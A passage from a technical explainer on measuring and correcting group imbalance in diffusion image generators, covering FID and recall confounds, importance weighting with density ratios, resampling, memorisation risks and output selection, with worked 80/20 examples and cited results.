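FID compares whole collections of images, so group proportions affect it directly. In the one-pixel version of the 80/20 example (A at −1, B at +1), if the pixel value is the only feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A balanced reference set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the 80/20 model's outputs have mean −0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. The table adds a third model that is balanced but produces washed-out images, with values of −0.8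 and +0.8.

| Model | FID, 50/50 reference | FID, 80/20 reference |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20, correct images | 0.40 | 0 |
| 50/50, correct images | 0 | 0.40 |
| 50/50, washed-out images | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Correcting the proportions lowers FID against the balanced reference from 0.40 to 0, although no individual image has improved. A correction that also washed out every image would still cut FID by 90%. When FID is measured against the 80/20 training data instead, the successful correction appears to make the model worse. The washed-out model scores slightly better on this comparison than the undamaged balanced model, because its standard deviation happens to match that of the 80/20 data.

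In real feature space, changing B's share by $\delta$ while each group's images stay the same moves the overall mean by $\delta$ times the difference between the group means. The first term of FID therefore changes with the square of that difference. Proportions should affect FID more for classes such as dogs and cats, whose Inception features differ greatly, than for groups of similar-looking portraits.

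Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, show that the content of images can dominate FID in practice too. When they increased the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50, an automatic quality score for individual images improved, but FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, got worse. They split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space and found that one direction accounted for two thirds of the increase in FID. This direction ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the extra steps moved the outputs further towards simple pictures. They did not study demographic groups, but the same method could estimate how much of an FID improvement lies along the direction separating two groups.

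A balanced reference set is the right choice for measuring how close the outputs are to the desired distribution. Kim and colleagues use FID for this purpose, comparing 50,000 generated images with all of their balanced data. A good score does not show that the correction preserved image quality. Choi and colleagues also compute FID against balanced data, and they warn that a model with little or no correction can score better because its images are slightly sharper. FID combines group proportions and image quality in one number, so it cannot show which had the larger effect on the score.

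### Recall

FID also combines the quality of individual images with their variety. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) cites earlier work in which two models had similar FID scores but differed in both respects. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) measures them separately. Around the features of each generated image $Y_j$, it draws a ball that reaches to the image's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the generated images. Recall is the fraction of the $N$ real images $X_i$ that fall inside at least one ball:

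$$\mathrm{recall}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[X_i\in\bigcup_j B(Y_j,\mathrm{NND}_k(Y_j))\right]$$

Here $B(Y_j,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $Y_j$, and $\mathrm{NND}_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. Precision, conversely, is the fraction of generated images that fall inside the balls around real ones. High precision means the outputs look realistic, and high recall means they cover the variety of the real images.

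Ideally, recall depends on which images a model can produce, not on how often it produces them. An 80/20 model and a 50/50 model with correct images both have a recall of 1. If a model produced no images of group B, its recall would be 0.5 against balanced data and 0.8 against the 80/20 data. Recall is therefore a poor measure of proportions but a useful check on a correction. A model could reach 50/50 by generating the same few B images repeatedly, and its lower recall would reveal this. In practice, estimated recall can be too high, because a generated image far from all the others gets a very large ball, which can cover real images unlike anything the model produces.

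### Separate scores for each group

The direct way to remove the effect of group proportions from a quality score is to compute it within each group, comparing generated B images only with real B images. In the one-pixel example, both groups then have an FID of 0 in the 80/20 model and 0.04 in the washed-out model, so the 80/20 model, which has the better images, now scores better.

For KL divergence, the separation is exact. If the groups do not overlap, the divergence from a target distribution $P$ to a model $Q$ is

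$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_a T(a)\ln\frac{T(a)}{Q(a)}+\sum_a T(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_a\,\Vert\,Q_a),$$

where $P_a$ and $Q_a$ are the within-group distributions. The first sum depends only on the group proportions, and the second averages the errors within the groups. No one knows the true density of real images, so an auditor cannot compute the second sum exactly, and within-group FID, precision and recall serve as substitutes.

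An average can also hide the fact that a model renders one group badly. Vérine and colleagues give an example where the group proportions are exactly right and the overall divergence is 1, but the divergence is 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. They also discarded surplus outputs from diffusion models trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, until the gender proportions matched the target. Precision and recall still differed substantially between men and women.

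Scoring each group separately requires reliable labels, which are hardest to get for the minority. The classifier from the earlier example labels 27% of the outputs as B, but 8 of those 27 percentage points are really A. About 30% of the supposed B images therefore belong to the wrong group, which would make B's FID too high even if every true B image were perfect. Checking the labels by hand, or keeping only images that the classifier labels with high confidence, reduces this contamination, although the second option may remove less typical members of the group.

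FID tends to be higher for smaller samples, so the auditor should score the same number of images from each group. If a model generates groups A and B in an 80/20 ratio, for example, 50,000 outputs contain 40,000 images of A and 10,000 of B. Groups also differ in how varied their real images are, so equal FID scores do not necessarily mean equal quality. Computing FID between two random halves of each group's real images gives a baseline for how low that group's score could reasonably go.

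## Reweighting the training data

A developer can correct the proportions a model learns without adding or removing any images, by changing how much each image counts in training. Importance weighting multiplies an image's loss by its density ratio, which is how much likelier the image is under the desired distribution $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ than under the biased distribution $p_{\mathrm{bias}}$ that the training images come from. For any loss $\ell$,

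$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\ell(x)]=\int p_{\mathrm{bias}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{bias}}(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{bias}}}[w(x)\,\ell(x)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{bias}}(x)}$$

Apart from sampling error, the weighted average loss on the biased images therefore equals the unweighted average loss on images from the desired distribution. Reweighting only works if every kind of image in the desired distribution also occurs in the biased one, because it can't add images of a missing group.

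In the 80/20 example, the within-group distributions cancel, so each group's weight is its target share divided by its share of the training data. The weights are $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for group A and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for group B. In a collection of 10,000 images, the 8,000 from A then count as 5,000, and so do the 2,000 from B.

The denoiser averages over the clean images that could have produced a noisy image. In that average, the weights multiply the odds that the noisy image came from B by $2.5/0.625=4$. In the one-pixel version, this raises the odds of B midway between the groups from 1:4 to even, as in the 50/50 model. The same two weights are correct at every noise level.

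### How much data the weights leave

Unequal weights make training noisier, because a few images contribute much of the loss. The effective sample size measures this cost:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of images. In the 80/20 example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is $0.8\times0.625^2+0.2\times2.5^2=1.5625$, so the effective sample size is $1/1.5625=64\%$ of the number of images. A weighted average over 10,000 such images is about as noisy as a plain average over 6,400 images from a balanced collection.

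Weighting two groups to an even target reduces the effective sample size to a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of the collection, where $p$ is the minority's share. This fraction is 36% for a 90/10 collection and about 4% for a 99/1 collection, where each minority image has a weight of 50. The weights also cause problems within the small batches typically used in training. With 128 images per batch, 28% of the batches from a 99/1 collection would contain no minority images, and in most of the others one or two minority images would supply about half of the loss or more. Drawing minority images more often, instead of weighting them, avoids these large changes between batches.

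Choi and colleagues suggest normalising the weights within each batch to reduce this kind of variance. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) uses such self-normalised weights when the target is a known energy function rather than a collection of images, and analyses the bias they introduce. This bias is large in the 99/1 example, where the minority ends up with about 40% of the total weight instead of 50% because batches without minority images still count in full.

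Another option is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power $\alpha$ below 1. In the 80/20 example, $\alpha=0.5$ raises the effective sample size from 64% to 90%, but B then makes up only a third of the outputs. Choi and colleagues tried powers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In this example, a power of 1.5 would overshoot, making B two thirds of the outputs.

Effective sample size measures noise but not variety. A 99/1 collection of 10,000 images has an effective size of about 400 but still contains only 100 different minority images, and the model has to learn everything about that group from them. Choi and colleagues warn about this effect in their own results. The groups become more balanced, but other features of the images vary less because the additional minority images come from a model that has seen few examples.

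### Estimating the weights without group labels

If every training image has a group label, a developer can calculate the weights by counting. Large collections often lack such labels. Choi and colleagues worked out an alternative for GANs that needs only a reference set. They train a classifier to tell reference images from biased ones, showing it equal numbers of each. If $c(x)$ is the probability it gives that image $x$ came from the reference set, then for an ideal classifier

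$$w(x)=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

In the 80/20 example, images from B are 2.5 times as common in the reference set as in the biased set. The ideal classifier therefore gives an image from B a probability of $0.5/(0.5+0.2)=0.714$ of coming from the reference set, which makes its weight $0.714/0.286=2.5$. For an image from A, the probability is 0.385 and the weight is 0.625. The classifier doesn't need labels for A and B. Outside image generation, *Marginal Girsanov Reweighting* (2025) adapts the method to correct biased simulations of dynamics over long timescales.

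The ideal classifier is right only 65% of the time in this example, because both sets contain both groups. A classifier that does much better must be recognising individual training images, and its weights will be wrong. Choi and colleagues check a classifier by comparing its cross-entropy (its training loss) with the lowest value any classifier can reach. The group shares determine this minimum if the groups do not overlap and look the same in both sets. For an 80/20 collection the minimum is 0.642, while guessing gives 0.693. On CelebA faces with 80% women, their classifier reached 0.650 when the reference set was as large as the biased one, so its weights were probably close to correct.

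The ratio compares whole distributions, not only group shares. If the people in the reference set are older, or photographed in better light, the weights will move the model towards those features as well. This can be useful when the reference set is carefully collected, but a developer who wants to change only the group proportions needs a reference set that matches the training data in every other respect.

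After training the classifier, Choi and colleagues trained a GAN on both sets together, using the estimated weights for the biased images and a weight of 1 for the reference images. When the biased set was 90% women, this reduced the fairness discrepancy by 49.3% compared with equal weights, averaged over reference sets ranging from a tenth of the biased set's size to its full size. The reduction was 23.9% with 80% women, and 32.5% with four groups defined by gender and black hair. Image quality was slightly worse. In the four-group test, weighting beat a simpler method by only 4.4%. That method trains the GAN with a label for which set each image came from, then uses the reference label to generate images.

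### Why clean images give poor weights

Kim and colleagues applied the same procedure to diffusion models and found that it often fails when the reference set is small. In their test on FFHQ faces, which matches the 80/20 example, the biased set had 40,000 images, 80% of them of women. They chose the images at random within each gender, so the correct weights are about 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. But with a reference set of 5,000 images, the classifier gave more than 75% of the images in the biased set a weight below 0.01.

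With weights this low on most of the biased set, the model trains on little more than the reference images. The classifier was overconfident, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the "density chasm", a known problem in which ratio estimates get worse when two distributions are far apart or when there are few samples from them. In the FFHQ test, the shortage of samples probably matters more, since the true distributions differ only in their gender shares. A large network can tell a few thousand faces apart from the rest by details unrelated to gender.

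Adding noise helps with both causes. It makes the two distributions more alike, and the same photograph yields a different noisy image each time, so the classifier has more varied examples and finds it harder to memorise them. Kim and colleagues therefore train one classifier on images at all noise levels, with the noise level $t$ as an additional input. It estimates a time-dependent density ratio,

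$$w_t(x_t)=\frac{p^t_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)}{p^t_{\mathrm{bias}}(x_t)},$$

where the two densities are those of noisy images from the desired and the biased distribution. This ratio equals the average of the clean images' weights, taken over the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. For the one-pixel version of the 80/20 example, it has these values:

| Signal left ($a$) | Typical of A | Midway | Typical of B |
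|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (almost pure noise) | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 (almost clean) | 0.625 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

Near pure noise the ratio is almost 1 everywhere, so estimating it introduces little error. Kim and colleagues measured the benefit of a time-dependent ratio on a two-dimensional toy problem with two bell-shaped groups, split 90/10 in the biased data and 50/50 in the reference data. Summed over all noise levels, its squared error was 39.1% of the error from using the clean-image ratio throughout.

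### One ratio as weight and as correction

Replacing the old weight in the loss with the new ratio would not remove the bias. The ratio depends only on the noisy image, so it is the same for every clean image that could have produced that noisy image. It changes how much errors on the noisy image count in the loss, but not which prediction minimizes the loss, so an ideal network would still learn the biased score.

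Kim and colleagues therefore also change the answer. The gradient of the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two scores:

$$\nabla\log w_t(x_t)=\nabla\log p^t_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)-\nabla\log p^t_{\mathrm{bias}}(x_t)$$

Adding this difference to the training target moves it from the biased score to the desired one. In the one-pixel example at $a=0.60$, the biased score midway between the groups is about −0.56, which pushes the image towards A. The correction there is +0.56, and the sum is 0. The full loss uses the ratio in both roles:

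$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac12\int_0^T\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_{\mathrm{bias}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t\mid x_0}\Big[\lambda(t)\,w_t(x_t)\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x_t,t)-\nabla\log p(x_t\mid x_0)-\nabla\log w_t(x_t)\big\rVert^2\Big]dt$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the score, $\lambda(t)$ sets the importance of each noise level, and $\nabla\log p(x_t\mid x_0)$ is the ordinary denoising target, which depends only on the added noise.

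The equivalence theorem of Kim and colleagues states that, with the exact ratio, this loss equals the score-matching loss for the desired distribution plus a constant that does not depend on the network:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac12\int_0^T\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p^t_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x_t,t)-\nabla\log p^t_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\big\rVert^2\Big]dt+C$$

For a fixed noisy image, the ordinary denoising targets average to the biased score, and the correction turns this average into the desired score. The weight turns an average over noisy images from the biased distribution into an average over those from the desired distribution. The network that minimises the loss therefore outputs the desired score at every noise level, and in the 80/20 example it would generate 50% B.

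Plain weighting with exact clean-image weights has the same minimiser. Kim and colleagues conclude that any difference between the two methods in their experiments comes entirely from how accurately the classifier estimates the ratio. That is the most likely explanation, although one loss could also have noisier gradients than the other.

*DiffRatio* (2025) supports taking the correction from a single ratio, although the evidence comes from a two-dimensional test on a different task, training generators that need only one denoising step. At all noise levels, the gradient of an estimated ratio was closer to the true difference between two scores than the difference between two separately trained score networks was, presumably because the two networks' errors add up.

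### Results with small reference sets

For the main test, Kim and colleagues used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class sizes that fall steeply from the most common class to the rarest. They drew the reference sets from the full, balanced collection of 50,000 images, which they also used to compute FID in the table.

| Training method | 500 reference images | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 16.47 | 10.77 | 5.19 |
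| Both sets, uncorrected | 12.99 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| Plain weighting | 15.79 | 8.19 | 4.28 |
| Time-dependent ratio | 11.51 | 5.59 | 4.06 |

With 500 reference images (5% of the size of the biased set), plain weighting was worse than no correction. Like the model trained on the reference set alone, it produced many nearly identical images. With 5,000 reference images, it was almost as good as the time-dependent method. The time-dependent method is therefore most useful when a balanced reference set is hard to collect, which is also when developers are most likely to want a correction.

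The "uncorrected" model is already partly corrected, because it draws half of its training images from the reference set and half from the biased set. In an 80/20 collection, that alone would raise B's share from 20% to 35%. The improvement over a model trained only on biased data would therefore probably be larger than the table shows.

The time-dependent method also had the best FID in every test on CIFAR-100 and FFHQ, though some margins were small. On FFHQ with 80% women and 500 reference images, it lowered FID from 7.29 without correction to 7.10, while plain weighting raised it to 11.30. With 5,000 reference images, the time-dependent method lowered FID from 4.88 to 4.49.

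For CelebA, Kim and colleagues also report each group's share, with a target of 25% per group. This test used the full training collection, with its natural imbalance, and a balanced reference set of 8,140 images. In this test, the uncorrected model did not use the reference set.

| | Women, hair not black | Men, hair not black | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
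| Training data | 46.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% | |
| Uncorrected | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 3.55 |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 2.82 |
| Plain weighting | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 2.43 |
| Time-dependent ratio | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 2.40 |

The total variation from equal shares is 0.228 for the uncorrected model, 0.143 for plain weighting and 0.088 for the time-dependent method, which removed about 61% of the imbalance. Part of the remaining imbalance may be measurement error. The model trained only on balanced images should score close to zero, but it scores 0.078, so either the attribute classifier undercounts black hair or the models generate it too rarely. The two weighting methods have almost the same FID despite their different group shares, so comparing them by FID alone would miss most of the benefit.

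### Which part of the loss does the work

Kim and colleagues tested the two roles of the ratio separately on CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images. With neither the time-dependent weights nor the score correction, FID was 12.99. The weights alone gave 13.27, which is slightly worse, as expected from the argument about the unchanged target. The score correction alone gave 11.62, and both together gave 11.51. With 2,500 reference images, the correction alone was slightly better than the combination (5.43 against 5.59). Nearly all of the method's benefit comes from the score correction, although its name refers to reweighting.

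Raising the same ratio to a power $\alpha$ adjusts the strength of the correction, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction. Kim and colleagues plotted bias against FID for several powers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the smallest reference sets. For plain weighting, the curve was close to a straight trade-off. Stronger weights reduced bias but raised FID, because they left the model with fewer useful images. For the time-dependent method, both measures improved as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, and its FID was clearly lower than that of plain weighting at equal bias.

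Kim and colleagues found no improvement from switching to the ordinary loss below a chosen noise level, even though the ratio is least accurate for nearly clean images and generation determines an image's group mostly at intermediate noise levels. As they raised the cut-off, the results moved gradually towards those of the uncorrected model.

An imperfect classifier can be enough. One trained for 1,500 steps instead of the usual 10,000 led to an FID of 11.52, though one from the very start of training made the results worse than no correction. The additional gradient increases the time per training batch from 0.26 to 0.34 seconds. Generation takes no longer, because the finished model doesn't need the classifier. Applying the correction to an uncorrected model during generation instead gave an FID of 12.15 at its best setting and took almost three times as long to produce the same images.

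Kim and colleagues also compared their results with the earlier GAN method. On CIFAR-10 with 500 reference images, a weighted GAN had an FID of 260, compared with 42 for an unweighted one. The weights had in effect reduced the data to the reference set, and GANs perform poorly on small datasets.

All of these models generate small images without text prompts. In their only test on a text-to-image system, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for the prompt "nurse" with about 50 reference images. In their example images, the original model generated only women, while the fine-tuned model also generated a male nurse. They did not measure the shares of men and women, so the test shows that the loss can work in such a system, but not how well.

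### Weighting methods from 2025 and 2026

Training a large model again for each new target is expensive. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, start from a trained base model instead. For each noisy example they calculate the base model's estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, and train a copy of the model towards

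$$\tilde\epsilon=\hat\epsilon+\eta\,w\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $w$ the estimated density ratio and $\eta$ a step size. Where the base model is already right, the two noise terms cancel on average and errors in the weight do no harm. The researchers prove that a step reduces the weighted loss if $\eta$ times the largest weight is below 2. They use $\eta=1$ and cut off all weights at 1.9.

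On a difficult synthetic dataset, a spiral in ten dimensions, fine-tuning with weights reduced the median distance between generated and true samples for rare combinations of attributes from the base model's 4.79 to 3.66. Training from scratch with weights gave a similar median, 3.77. Fine-tuning took 40 passes through the data, compared with 100 to 200 for the other models. On an easier dataset, neither weighting method made much difference.

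This does not yet show that the method would balance an image generator. Sakurai and Yamanishi tested it on synthetic data, tables and numerical representations of text. Their model also receives the attributes as inputs, so weights that depend only on the attributes do not change its ideal prediction, just as weights on noisy images do not. They can only change which errors training reduces most in an imperfect network. Even random weights between 0 and 1.9 reduced the median distance on the spiral, from 4.57 to 4.23. By contrast, a generator that receives the prompt "nurse" without a gender must make different predictions to produce different gender shares.

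The cut-off also makes it harder to correct for rare groups. If ordinary weighted training used it in the 80/20 example, B would reach 43% instead of 50%. In a 99/1 collection, where the minority's correct weight is 50, its share would rise only from 1% to 3.7%. *A Generative Framework for Causal Estimation via Importance-Weighted Diffusion Distillation* (2025) similarly warns that careless clipping of weights in causal inference can cancel the intended correction. A smaller $\eta$ would permit larger weights, but each round of fine-tuning would then change the model less.

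*Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation* (Song, Gim and Choi, 2025) describes a method that needs neither labels nor a reference set. Flow matching pairs samples of random noise with training images. This method chooses pairs that lie close together and may use an image less often if it is far from everything else. The majority score $s(x)$ measures how often the pairing uses an image relative to its share of the data, and tends to be low for rare kinds of image. The loss then weights each image by $s(x)^{-k}$. With $k=1$, the weights cancel the distortion from the pairing, and the model learns the original proportions. With a larger $k$, the model should in theory learn a distribution proportional to $s(x)^{-(k-1)}$ times the data distribution, which favours rare images.

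This method does not specify a target. Suppose that in the 80/20 example the score is 1.1 for A and 0.6 for B. A $k$ of about 3.3 would then give equal shares, but $k=10$ would give 98% B. Without group labels, a developer could not tell which $k$ to use. Constrained training instead learns the weights from a stated limit.

In practice the effect was much weaker than in this calculation. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with a largest class 100 times the size of its smallest, Song and colleagues improved FID from 14.57 to 11.03 against equally long-tailed test data, but only from 25.46 to 24.06 against balanced data. Their best scores came at $k=10$, and the generated images' class shares moved closer to those of the skewed data, with the average relative error falling from 0.84 to 0.40. The strong weights apparently made up for the model's tendency to neglect rare classes, which is useful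 for image variety, but they did not balance the classes as a 50/50 target would require.

A contrastive loss can also improve rare classes during training, without weights. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) uses this method and reports an FID about 20% better overall and 30% better for the rare classes on a long-tailed version of ImageNet. The user chooses the class in this setting, so the gain is in how well the model renders rare classes rather than in how often they appear.

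## Resampling the training data or the outputs

A developer can change how often each image appears instead of how much it counts. Researchers call this "resampling" at two stages. Before training, it means drawing the training images in new proportions. After training, it means generating more images than the user needs and keeping a selection that matches the target.

### Undersampling and oversampling

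Suppose the 80/20 collection has 10,000 images. Undersampling discards images of A until the groups are the same size, which leaves 2,000 of each. Oversampling keeps everything and shows each image of B four times, so one pass through the data contains 8,000 images of A and 8,000 of B. To do this, developers usually fill each place in a batch by picking a group at random with the target probabilities and then picking an image from that group, rather than copying files.

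Undersampling discards three quarters of the images of A. In a 99/1 collection of the same size, it would keep only 200 images. Undersampling makes sense when the collection is so large that the minority alone would be enough to train on. Oversampling keeps every image but, like weighting, adds no variety to B.

### Why resampling can train better than reweighting

Oversampling and reweighting give the same expected loss when each group's probability of being drawn, multiplied by its weight, is the same under both methods. For example, if group B makes up 20% of the training data, giving its images a weight of 2.5 yields 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Resampling so that B makes up half of the draws, with a weight of 1, also yields 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

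However, training uses small random batches, and their share of minority images varies a lot. If minority images make up 1% of the data, a batch of 64 contains none about 53% of the time ($0.99^{64}\approx0.53$). Resampling to equal shares puts about 32 in each batch, which avoids the large swings between batches that weights cause.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, worked out the consequences. Let $a_i$ be group $i$'s target share, $f_i$ its share of the data and $g_i$ its gradient, the direction in which its loss pushes the network. The average squared gradient from one draw is

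$$\text{resampling: }\sum_i a_i\,g_i^2,\qquad\qquad \text{reweighting: }\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{f_i}\,g_i^2$$

If the two groups' gradients are equally large, the reweighted figure is 1.56 times the resampled one in the 80/20 example and 25 times in a 99/1 collection. These factors equal one divided by the effective sample sizes, 64% and 4%.

An and colleagues used a one-parameter model to show how this noise can make training fail. One group's loss has its minimum at −1 and the other's at +1, and each loss is flat on the other side of zero. Their conditions imply that resampled training stays near the minority's minimum, which is the right answer here, for any learning rate up to 2. With reweighting, the limit is 2 divided by the minority's weight, so it falls to 0.8 for the 80/20 example and 0.04 for a 99/1 split. Above that limit, training can jump away from the right answer even if it starts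 there. At smaller learning rates, reweighted training can still end up at the wrong minimum more often than the right one, because the noise is greater around the minority's minimum.

An and colleagues also trained small neural networks on real data. In a test, the networks predicted which bank customers would open a deposit account; about one in nine did. The area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.928 with no correction.

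The equal expected losses and the variance formula carry over to diffusion training because they hold for any loss that averages over images. The learning-rate limits don't carry over, because they assume plain gradient descent and two groups that pull one parameter in opposite directions. A large denoising network can fit both groups at once, and diffusion models usually train with Adam, which adapts its step sizes. An and colleagues found that resampling did better in neural-network tests even with Adam, but they tested only classification and regression and left unsupervised learning to future work. Choi and colleagues noticed no extra variance when they trained GANs with weighted losses. The choice between resampling and reweighting probably matters little for an 80/20 split, but resampling looks safer at 99/1.

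The analysis also assumes that a repeated example is as good as a new one, so it leaves out a disadvantage of oversampling.

### Memorising repeated images

A diffusion model that trains on the same image often enough will start to reproduce it. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 64 images repeated between 2 and 800 times. The repeats made up between a fifth and a quarter of the training data, but copies of those 64 images made up a third of the outputs (16,605 of 50,000). Memorisation may be limited to the repeated images. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that models trained with a duplicated subset memorised the duplicates but still produced new images resembling the rest of the data.

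In a second experiment, López Amado and colleagues added repeated images to a set of 10,000 and generated 100,000 samples. Copies began to appear when an image occurred about eight times in the set. Balancing a collection of that size gives each minority image the same training weight as 2.5 ordinary images when the split is 80/20, which is well below eight, and as 50 when it is 99/1, which is far above.

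The comparison is rough because oversampling repeats a whole group rather than isolated images. Each image of B keeps the same share of group B, so it doesn't stand out from similar images as a lone duplicate does. But the network still trains on it four times as often as on an image of A, and may start to memorise it while still learning A. Weights carry a similar risk, since a weight of 4 gives an image as much influence on the expected loss as four copies.

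Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, studied this timing in a simplified model of diffusion training. With fewer images of a class, the model learns the class in general later and memorises the individual images sooner. Changing the class shares so that the model learns the classes at closer times moves their memorisation times further apart. How varied a class is mattered more than its share, and tests on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, broadly agreed with the theory. Nicoletti and colleagues changed the number of different images rather than repeating the same ones. Repetition adds no new examples, so it should make early memorisation worse. A developer who stops training before memorisation begins may have to stop earlier for B than is ideal for A.

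In tests on image generators, class resampling reduced variety. The tests used long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. In CIFAR100-LT, the rarest classes have five images each.

| Dataset and resampling | FID without → with | Recall without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-LT, fully balanced | 7.38 → 10.50 | 52% → 49% |
| ImageNet-LT, partial, 250,000 steps | 33.8 → 28.1 | 19.1% → 17.3% |
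| ImageNet-LT, partial, 900,000 steps | 19.9 → 16.7 | 18.6% → 16.6% |

The first row comes from Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models*, and the others from *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*. FID got worse in one study and better in the other, but recall fell in every row. The strength of the resampling may explain part of the difference in FID. However, a milder version on CIFAR100-LT, which drew classes in proportion to the square root of their size, gave an FID of 9.72 and the lowest recall of all, 47%.

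### Class-balancing diffusion models

Qin and colleagues proposed a training loss that lets rare classes borrow from common ones, without repeating any images. Their models receive a class label as input, so the aim is again better images of the rare classes rather than more of them. For a noisy image $x_t$ of class $y$, the main part of the loss is

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\rVert^2+\tau t\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y')]\rVert^2$$

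The first term is the ordinary denoising error. The second pulls the network's estimate for the correct class $y$ towards its estimate for a randomly chosen class $y'$. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the estimate for $y'$ as a constant. With $\tau=0.001$ and 1,000 noise levels, the pull is strongest for the noisiest images, where classes differ least. A further term, with a quarter of the weight, pulls the estimate for $y'$ towards the one for $y$.

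With unlimited data, this pull would only do harm, because it moves each class away from its correct estimate. It helps when a class has so few images that its own estimate is unreliable. On CIFAR100-LT, it lowered FID from 7.38 to 6.26 and raised recall from 52% to 57%. Fine-tuning a trained model, with $y'$ drawn equally from all classes, lowered FID to 5.85. The method also lowered FID on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-100, from 3.11 to 2.72.

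Later comparisons are less favourable. The table gives FID scores from *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment* for methods including its own and OCLT, another method for long-tailed data.

| Training method | CIFAR100-LT | TinyImageNet-LT | Places-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 7.09 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Class-balancing | 6.52 | 20.9 | 15.2 |
| OCLT | 6.23 | 17.7 | 13.0 |
| Contrastive alignment | 5.99 | 15.2 | 12.0 |

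Class-balancing helped on CIFAR100-LT but was worse than ordinary training on the other two datasets. The contrastive method also shares information between classes, but it does so by pulling each class's estimate towards the network's estimate without a label. A second term pushes the network's internal representations of different images apart to preserve variety. On TinyImageNet-LT, the new losses alone and resampling alone each gave an FID of 17.2, and combining them gave the 15.2 in the table, so resampling can be useful alongside a method that counteracts repetition.

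Researchers disagree about how much classes should share. *CORAL* (2025) finds that rare classes already overlap with common ones inside the network and links this overlap to the poor quality of rare-class images. It separates the classes and reports better quality and variety on long-tailed versions of CIFAR. *PoGDiff* (2025) points out that class-balancing assumes a fixed list of labels, and finds that it does poorly on rare subjects when the input is free text.

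### Synthetic minority images

A developer can also add generated images of the underrepresented group. In the 80/20 example, B would need 6,000 generated images to match A's 8,000. *DiffuLT* (2024) trains a class-balancing diffusion model on the long-tailed data itself, then uses it to generate extra images of the rare classes.

Such images avoid exact repetition, but a generator trained only on the original 2,000 images of B has no other information about that group. Qin and colleagues tested this approach with an image classifier trained on CIFAR100-LT. Its recall, here the share of each class's test images that it labels correctly, was 39%. Adding 50,000 images from an ordinary diffusion model raised recall to 44%, and adding images from a class-balancing model raised it to 47%. A classifier trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 reached 67%, so synthetic images closed less than a third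 of the gap.

*DiffuLT* also aims to improve classifiers. A generator retrained on synthetic images could gain less than a classifier would, because it would learn to reproduce the images' flaws, while a classifier only needs the images to be recognisable. Images from a generator trained on other data could add real variety, but they would also bring in that generator's biases.

### Selecting finished images

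If a trained model produces good images in the wrong proportions, the developer can leave the model unchanged and select among its outputs. Rejection sampling keeps each image with a probability proportional to its group's target share divided by its output share. In the 80/20 example, this means keeping every B and a quarter of the As. Out of 100 generated images, about 20 of each group remain, so the model must generate about 2.5 images for each one kept. Selection within each group is random, so the distribution within each group does not change.

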